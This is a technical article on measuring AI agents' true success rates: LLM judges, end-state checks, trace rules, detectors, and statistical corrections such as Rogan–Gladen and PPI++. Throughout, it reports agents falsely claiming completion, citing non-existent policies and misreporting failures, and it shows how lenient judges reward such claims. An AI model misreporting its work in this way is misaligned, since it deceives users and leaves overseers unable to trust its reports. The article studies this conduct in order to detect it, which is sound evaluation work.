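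The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, made the opposite error from the judges in Advani's study. It accepted no failed runs, but it accepted only 13 of the 33 successful copies and none of the 40 successful deletions. The result was "not determined" for 44 of the 56 deletions, a label the researchers also used when they could not parse the judge's reply. The judge's caution was reasonable because it saw the trace but not the state of the service. A judge like this is a poor source of final verdicts, but a developer could check the service's state for the runs it leaves undecided.

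A single state read worked well for copies but badly for deletions. A read that met the full condition before the deadline would have counted as a success, so the nine wrongly accepted deletions must have been read too late or checked against less than the full condition. In the refund case, a developer who reads the database too early could similarly count a refund as complete before the payment system rejects it.

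In a second experiment, a program released the agent's report only after the state check had passed. Otherwise it started the agent again or waited. Of 112 copying runs, half of them with the added delay, 109 ended as verified completions and three as unverified. Later reads contradicted none of the 109. The check added 5 to 17% to the model costs of the two agents for which the researchers had bills. "Verified" here means only that the file's size matched, because the program did not compare its contents.

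### What an end-state check misses

Even a correct state check covers only part of what can go wrong in a refund run:

| Fault | State check for the refund | Rules over the tool calls | Judge with the policy and both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never called the refund tool | catches it | catch it | should catch it |
| The service accepted the refund, then rejected it | catches it if the read is late enough | miss it | should catch it if the state check did |
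| The agent paid without checking eligibility | misses it | catch it if a rule requires the check | may catch it |
| The agent paid, then cited a policy that doesn't exist | misses it | miss it | may catch it |

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call the last two cases "corrupt success", meaning that the run reaches the correct end state but the agent breaks a rule or misinforms the customer on the way. They studied airline and retail tasks from the original tau-bench, with four attempts per task. The judge, GPT-5, received the shop's or airline's policy, the benchmark's correct answer and the full trace, and scored each run 1 or 0 on six criteria. The criteria were whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to do, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A run counted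 as a clean success only if the benchmark passed it and all six scores were 1.

| Agent | Domain | Benchmark success rate | Clean success rate | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
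| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Counting only successes without a violation also changes the ranking. Mistral beats Kimi on retail tasks by the benchmark's measure but loses to it on this stricter one. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

These shares depend on a strict definition, under which a single unanswered question disqualifies a run, just as a forbidden payment does. Only some of the violations resemble false completion claims. In the airline domain, mismatches between what the agent said and what it did made up 18.9% of GPT-5's violations, 14.7% of Mistral's and 2.2% of Kimi's. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them. That supports the judge's flags, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed or whether GPT-5 was lenient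 towards its own runs. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in legal agents, which sometimes reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

The manual review also found errors in the benchmark's own checks. In some tasks, the database comparison marked a legitimate alternative as a failure even though a written criterion accepted it. In other runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act, and some of these runs counted as successes by accident. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of how well agents report their progress, rebuilt its test environment three times after finding defects, including one in a check of a time field and another in the replacement for that check. State checks need testing like any other program, and a developer can test a new one on several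 runs that people have confirmed as successes and failures.

### Rules over the trace

A rule-based program can also check whether the agent looked at the evidence it needed. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a program that records which documents an agent searched for, opened and cited, then compares them with a list of what the task required and what was off limits. Flynt tested it on a simulated company with 72 people and records in nine systems, including Slack and the document-sharing tool Confluence.

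One question was whether anyone had created a Confluence page involving an employee called Jamie on a particular day. Such a page existed, but the agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never opened it and answered that there was none. Flynt then gave the question and the agent's answer to two judges. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90, crediting the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date", and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85.

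GroundEval gave the same run 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its search. For questions about whether something is absent, it weights the answer at 0.3 and the search at 0.7, so the total was 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. The formula also multiplies the total by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of forbidden accesses, but this run had none. The zero that Flynt contrasts with the judges' scores comes from comparing the answer with the known truth, not from the trace. The judges had neither the truth nor the trace, so the case shows what a judge cannot learn from an answer alone, but not how they would have scored the run if they had seen the list of opened documents.

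The trace rule is still valuable because it works without an answer key. An agent that never opened the page has no basis for saying that the page doesn't exist, even if it is right. Smyth and colleagues' coverage measure in OverclaimBench applies the same logic to files that an agent claims to have read.

But opening a document doesn't mean the agent understood it. On another question, the agent opened the right ticket, which listed a related message thread, but it never followed the reference, and it reached the wrong conclusion. The agent's search still scored 0.637. GroundEval also misses evidence that a developer placed in the prompt beforehand, because no tool call records it. Its list of required documents starts as a draft based on an observed run, so a human reviewer has to add any required documents that the agent didn't access in that run.

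### Giving the judge facts or tools

Some claims need both measurement and interpretation. The judge in OverclaimBench, for example, worked from a measured list of read and unread files. Images of the final state can serve the same purpose. On the 23 tasks in *RUIBench* whose outcome is visible, a judge working from a robot's last camera images recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false completion claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again.

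A judge can also inspect the live machine after an agent has finished, as the verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) does. In one case, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other judges passed the run, but the verifier checked the device's media storage and failed it. In another case, the same two judges wrongly failed a run in which the app's playback database showed that the agent had queued the items in the right order. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often each judge errs.

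Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much tools help LLM judges on 516 agent runs. For runs that changed files, databases or office documents, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state. The same model then judged each run with and without tools for inspecting that state. The table gives F1 scores in percent, where F1 is 2PR/(P + R), P is the share of passed runs that succeeded, and R is the share of successful runs that the judge passed.

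| Type of run | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File systems | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |

Tools helped in every row, but on files and databases, GPT-5 mini with tools barely beats a judge that passes every run. If half of the runs succeeded, such a judge has an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1/1.5, or 66.7%, and the benchmark's sets are roughly balanced. The gains were largest for office documents, perhaps because a slide's layout is harder to reconstruct from a list of actions than a table's contents.

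Shi and colleagues conclude that a weaker model with tools can match the best models without them. Their results support this for DeepSeek, which scored 77.3% overall with tools, including on web-search tasks, compared with 75.1% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. GPT-5 mini with tools scored lower than both, at 72.4%. Letting the judge take more steps raised its scores, but more reasoning before each step did not reliably help. The benchmark doesn't report false completion claims separately, so it is unclear how much tools help with those.

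When a developer knows exactly what state to expect, a fixed program is a cheaper way to check it. A judge with tools is more useful when the requirement is hard to write as a query, such as whether the text on a slide is in the position the user described.

### Word-frequency detectors

Advani proposes detectors that find suspicious runs much faster than an LLM judge. They count words and two-word phrases in the trace and give more weight to those that few other traces contain. A simple statistical model then learns which of them distinguish false successes from true ones. One detector takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge call.

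On customer-service runs from tau2-bench, the detectors had these AUROCs:

| Test runs | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, so the same tasks can occur in training | 0.913 | 0.940 |
| From an agent model absent from training | 0.904 | 0.913 |
| From tasks absent from training | 0.849 | 0.825 |
| From the other domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 |

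The detectors transfer well to new agents but poorly to new domains, because much of what they learn is vocabulary. With 100 labelled runs of each kind from the new domain, logistic regression improved from 0.693 to 0.827, while the decision trees got worse. False successes make up about 10% of airline and retail runs, so finding 100 of them requires first checking about 1,000 runs by some other method.

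The training labels are another weakness because a phrase list defined the false successes, and the detector's strongest features include "has been" and "successfully", which are on that list. Advani found that removing the 30 strongest features hardly changed the AUROC, so the detector doesn't depend on a few trigger phrases. The AppWorld result, an AUROC of 0.953, avoids the overlap, but it measures how well the detector separates false successes from honest failures, which a developer could already do by reading the agent's status field.

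Advani's main practical claim is that the detector finds 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. If people review the 10% of runs ranked most suspect, the detector finds 72% of all false successes (its recall), while the judge finds 13%. Precision, the share of reviewed runs that are false successes, is 50% for the detector and 58% for the judge.

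The two recall figures are not comparable because they come from sets with very different proportions of false successes. If b is that proportion and r is the share of runs reviewed, the false successes found make up precision × r of all runs, which also equals recall × b, so b = precision × r / recall. This gives 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the detector's set and 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge's. With 10% of runs reviewed, a perfect ranking would find all the false successes in the detector's set but only 10/45, or 22%, of those in the judge's.

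The published figures also allow a rough correction. The judge's threshold flagged 13% of the false successes and about 7.6% of the true ones. If 7% of the runs in a set were false successes, reviewing the 10% that the judge ranked most suspect would find about 16% of them. The detector would still find about 4.5 times as many false successes as the judge, compared with the published 5.5 times. The correction is small because the judge's ranking is close to random, and such a ranking finds about the same share of false successes as the share of runs it flags, however common false successes are.

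The 72% may be a bigger problem, because the detector had probably trained on other runs of the same tasks. Its published recall and precision at three review rates imply an AUROC of at least about 0.85, and probably above 0.9. That is higher than the 0.825 for unseen tasks and consistent with the 0.940 for the random selection. If the suspicion scores of true and false successes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.825 corresponds to a recall of about 45%, and the detector's advantage over the judge would be about threefold.

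AUROC does not depend on the proportion of false successes, so the gap between 0.825 for the detector and 0.640 for the best judge is better evidence. It can still depend on the mix of domains. Telecom supplied 44% of the true successes but only 15 of the 616 false ones, so a detector that only recognized telecom runs and ranked them as safe would have an AUROC of 0.71. Advani balanced the judges' set across domains, which should make this shortcut less useful there. On that set, the detector had an AUROC of 0.834, which suggests a real advantage if its training data excluded those runs. Combining its score with the judge's raised the AUROC to 0.855.

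Advani recommends using the detectors only to choose which runs to review, and checking the system state directly where errors would have serious consequences. A detector trained on older agents may also become less accurate as agents' wording changes. One trained on runs from 2024 had an AUROC of 0.73 on the newer tau2-bench runs.

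## What drift and false passes do to a reported success rate

Developers usually publish only the share of runs that the judge passed. That share depends on the agent's true success rate and on how often the judge passes failed runs or fails successful ones, so it can rise or fall while the agent stays the same.

### From true success to reported success

Let θ be the agent's true success rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-pass rate. The reported rate p is then

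p = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f.

Suppose a refund agent succeeds in 60% of its runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-pass rate of 0.30. Successful runs add 0.60 × 0.95, or 57 points, to the reported rate, and failed runs add 0.40 × 0.30, or 12 points, so the developer reports 69%. If the judge drifts to a false-pass rate of 0.40, failed runs add 16 points and the reported rate rises to 73%, although the agent has not changed. Averaging over hundreds of runs removes most of the rerun variance but does not correct for a shift in the false-pass rate.

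Rearranging the formula gives p = f + θ × (s − f), so the judge also understates the differences between agents. With the original error rates, a true improvement from 60% to 70% appears as a rise from 69% to 75.5%.

An imperfect judge can also understate success. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the reported rate is too high when θ is below f/(f + 1 − s) and too low when θ is above it. In the refund example this threshold is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would score 88.5%. A very strict judge understates success much more. The judge in Orzechowski and colleagues' file-copying test would have reported a 23% success rate for agents that succeeded 59% of the time.

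### Two equally good agents with different scores

The false-pass rate also depends on the agent, because judges miss some kinds of failure more often than others. Suppose a judge passes 70% of failed runs that end in a false completion claim and 10% of other failed runs. If a share c of an agent's failed runs end in false completion claims, the judge's false-pass rate for that agent is 0.7c + 0.1(1 − c).

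| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Failures that end in a false claim | 20% | 80% |
| Judge's false-pass rate | 22% | 58% |
| Reported success rate | 65.8% | 80.2% |

Agent B scores 14.4 points higher only because it misreports more of its failures. The judge's two pass rates are hypothetical, but agents do differ this much in how often they misreport failures. In Advani's customer-service runs, false successes made up 13% of one model's failures and 79% of another's.

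Scoring each run several times and taking the majority verdict can widen the gap. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that it can increase this kind of bias as well as reduce it. If the judge's verdicts are independent, a majority vote of three would pass 78.4% of the false claims and 2.8% of the honest failures. The two agents would then score 66.7% and 84.9%.

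Judges' error rates also vary between agents for reasons unrelated to false claims. Jiapeng Li found that judges accept more failed patches from capable coding agents, and this also held for eight configurations of a different agent, OpenHands. In a separate randomized test, adding the agents' final messages to a prompt with only the issue and the patch did not make the judges accept more failed patches. Confident wording therefore doesn't explain the pattern in this setting, where the judges could read the code.

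Sensitivity can vary just as much. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web-agent runs, which they did not repeat. In that analysis, three judges passed 84 to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18 to 48% of those among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent that takes more steps to do the same work could get a much lower score.

### Finding out what changed

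Suppose the reported rate rises from 69% to 73% after the developer releases a new version of the refund agent. Three quite different changes could each produce that rise:

| What changed | Verdicts on old anchor traces | Fresh labels on the new agent's traces |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's false-pass rate rose from 30% to 40% | More failed runs pass | 60% true success, 40% false-pass rate |
| False claims rose from a third of the agent's failures to half | No change | 60% true success, 40% false-pass rate |
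| The agent's true success rate rose from 60% to 66.2% | No change | 66.2% true success, 30% false-pass rate |

The second row uses the judge that passes 70% of false claims and 10% of honest failures.

If the false-pass rate rises on newly labelled traces, the judge may have become more lenient or the agent may be making more false claims. The anchor set can show whether the judge has changed, because its scores change only if the judge does. For the same reason, it cannot show whether a higher reported success rate comes from more false claims or from real progress. The developer needs both checks, and should also record which of the newly labelled failures end in a false claim.

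Detecting a small change takes many fresh labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in true success from 60% to 66.2%, the developer would need about 960 labelled runs of each version, assuming the runs are independent. Fewer may be enough if both versions attempt the same tasks.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, solving the pass-rate formula for θ gives the true success rate:

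θ = (p − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the refund example, it gives (0.69 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.39/0.65, or 60%. The correction is reliable only if the error rates are current. If the judge's false-pass rate drifts to 0.40 and the developer still uses 0.30, the result is 0.43/0.65, or 66.2%. The agent has not improved, but its corrected success rate rises by more than six points, while the uncorrected rate rises by four.

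The denominator, s − f, measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. Statisticians call it Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator, as the approximate variance of the corrected rate shows:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

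where n is the number of judged runs, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes.

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 runs and the developer separately labels 200 more, of which 120 succeeded and 80 failed. The corrected success rate then has a 95% margin of error of ±8.4 points. Estimating the rate from the 200 labels alone would give a margin of ±6.8 points.

Lee and colleagues calculated that, with a very large number of judged runs, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must exceed about 85% accuracy for the corrected rate to be more precise than labels alone. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps if the true success rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on chat comparisons from Chatbot Arena met the conditions for the correction to help, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark.

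When J is zero, the reported success rate cannot be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case at a company whose agent takes food and drink orders. The automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. If a gate passes everything, the reported rate is 100% however well or badly the agent performs.

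The language model behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a fault in the shopping cart or order confirmation, and the model scored 113 of them under "brand voice" because its rubric had no suitable category. But the gate did not use the rubric scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. Testing only how well the model detected faults would have missed this cause of false passes.

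### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the labels instead of the judge's error rates. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the method combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. For a judged success rate, the estimate is

labelled success rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on all runs − judge's pass rate on labelled runs).

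Suppose 58% of the labelled runs succeeded, and the judge passed 67% of the labelled runs and 69% of all runs. The labelled sample was probably slightly harder than average. The original form of PPI, with λ = 1, gives an estimate of 58 + (69 − 67) = 60%.

A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimize the variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the best value as roughly θ(1 − θ)J/[p(1 − p)]. In the refund example, λ is 0.73 and the estimate is 59.5%. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one from the labels alone.

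The table compares the two corrections for the same 60% agent, with 1,000 judged runs, 200 labelled ones and a sensitivity of 0.95. The margins are for 95% intervals, in percentage points. Labels alone would give a margin of ±6.8.

| False-pass rate | J | Reported rate | Rogan–Gladen margin | PPI++ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 61% | ±5.5 | ±4.3 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 69% | ±8.4 | ±5.3 |
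| 0.50 | 0.45 | 77% | ±12.5 | ±6.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 85% | ±20.6 | ±6.4 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 91% | ±42.9 | ±6.7 |

A weak judge makes the Rogan–Gladen estimate almost useless but does little harm to PPI++. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found in simulations that PPI++ has the greatest advantage when the judge is weak.

The judge saves fewer labels when the developer compares two versions on the same tasks, because both versions tend to succeed on the same ones and the judge has fewer real differences to detect. In Jiapeng Li's simulated audits of coding agents, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%.

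PPI also needs labelled runs that are representative of the runs being judged. Suppose the developer reuses labels from an older version that succeeded 50% of the time, and the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. The judge would have passed 62.5% of the old runs, so PPI with λ = 1 gives 50 + (69 − 62.5) = 56.5% instead of 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 60%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it when labelled and judged runs have different success rates.

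Developers may want to label suspicious runs more often, but a simple average of those labels would then understate the success rate. Ameur and colleagues avoid this by choosing runs at random with known probabilities and weighting each label by the inverse of its run's probability. If developers label half of the suspicious runs and a tenth of the others, each correction counts twice for a suspicious run and ten times for any other run. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor.

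### Labels from another agent

Lee and colleagues argue that a developer can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them in the Rogan–Gladen correction for every agent. They assume that those rates depend only on whether a run succeeded, but the rates also differ between the two refund agents.

Suppose the developer labels only agent A's runs and finds a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-pass rate of 0.22. The correction gives the right rate for agent A, 60%, but for agent B it gives (0.802 − 0.22)/0.73, or 79.7%. The two agents are equally good, yet agent B leads by 14.4 points in the raw scores and by 19.7 points in the corrected ones. If the developer labels only agent B's runs instead, the error is larger and underestimates agent A, whose corrected rate is 21%.

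Ameur and colleagues derive the size of this error. If the labels come from agent A, the corrected rate for agent B is wrong by

[θ(s_B − s_A) + (1 − θ)(f_B − f_A)]/(s_A − f_A),

where θ is agent B's true success rate. Here only the false-pass rates differ, so the error is 0.4 × 0.36/0.73, or 19.7 points.

Jiapeng Li measured the effect on 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents, using test results as the reference. Correcting the newer agent's score with error rates from the older one increased the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In eight of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the interval from the judge's uncorrected verdicts showed an improvement that the test results could not establish.

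The correction can also strengthen a wrong conclusion. Fiedler compared two models on biology exam questions, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J values, 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, were a clear warning. Even the more robust method, PPI++ with separate labels for each model, was inaccurate with such a weak judge. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also excluded the true difference.

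Ameur and colleagues simulated a developer trying to avoid relabelling by matching runs on visible features. They defined 48 types of run by length, kind of task and number of tool calls. Even with 4,800 labels, about a fifth of the runs were in types with too few labels, and the average error was 7.7 points. Randomly auditing 12% of each agent's own runs reduced the error to about two points. They built the simulation so that the judge's error rates depended on the type of run, so it doesn't show how large the problem is in practice. Together with Li's results, though, it is a good reason to label runs from the agent whose score the developer will publish.

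### Reliability coefficients that describe the responses

Some evaluators try to avoid labels altogether by borrowing reliability statistics from educational testing. One of these is KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which needs only the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on a list of criteria:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/v),

where K is the number of criteria, pⱼ the share of responses that pass criterion j, and v the variance of the total scores. None of these terms compares a verdict with the truth.

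For example, suppose a perfect judge applies ten criteria and half of the agent runs meet each one. If the runs meet the criteria independently, v is 2.5 and KR-20 is 0. If half of the runs meet all ten criteria and the rest meet none, v is 25 and KR-20 is 1. The coefficient goes from its usual minimum to its maximum even though the judge is perfect in both cases.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, compared KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, for a judge's verdicts and for the correct ones. The test used 210 constructed answers to science questions, each containing a known selection of ten claims, so the correct verdicts were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts on 180 of them. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, even though 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong.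 The near-match was partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised KR-20.

In simulations with a constant error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied in quality. A judge with a 20% error rate on a varied set had almost the same KR-20 (0.457) as one with a 10% error rate on a more uniform set (0.451). For verdicts that contained no errors, two other borrowed statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 and from 0.75 to 0.85, respectively.

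The study used one judge and short artificial answers, but the argument follows from the formula and also applies to agent runs. KR-20 can show whether a rubric's criteria rank runs consistently. Zhu recommends describing the judge by publishing its false accepts and false rejects for each criterion. The science judge accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

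### What a published score should disclose

A reader can check a judged success rate only if the developer publishes the information behind it. For the refund agent, the disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model version, settings, full prompt, rubric, and which parts of the trace it reads |
| Raw result | The judge passed 690 of 1,000 runs; no unreadable replies |
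| Labels | State checks and two people labelled a further 200 runs of the same agent, chosen at random |
| Judge's accuracy | Passed 114 of 120 successes (95%) and 24 of 80 failures (30%) |
| False completion claims | 27 of the 80 failures; the judge passed 19 of these and 5 of the other 53 |
| Corrected result | 60%, with a 95% interval of 54.7 to 65.3% (PPI++) |
| Stability | Share of verdicts that changed in five reruns |
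| Drift | Date of the last anchor test and its result for each version of the judge |

The report should include both the raw and corrected rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, gives both, along with its judge's sensitivity (87.1%) and false-pass rate (3.2%), so readers can repeat the calculation and see where the correction matters. At those values, the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged but reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

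When comparing agents, Fiedler also recommends publishing J for each agent and the difference in J, with confidence intervals. If J clearly differs, the agents need separate error rates. They may need them even if the interval for the difference includes zero. In Fiedler's mathematics test, that interval included zero for both judges, yet a correction using shared error rates still found a false difference between two almost equally accurate models.

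Results from a second judge can show how much a ranking depends on the first. In Ayyagari's chat benchmarks, 12 of 15 expected orderings between models held in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 held for every judge that evaluated them.

The developer should also explain how they calculated the confidence interval, because the usual method can make it far too narrow. Tasks from the same software project tend to succeed or fail together. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 40 projects with ten tasks each. Treating all 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between agents in 18.8% of the simulations, compared with 3.5% when the test grouped tasks by project. The developer should also state when they decided to stop collecting labels. In another simulation, the researchers recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000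 runs, and the interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of cases.

If J is small or clearly differs between agents, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the best-looking result. For the refund agent, that could mean publishing the success rate from the 200 labelled runs alone, 60% ± 6.8 points.
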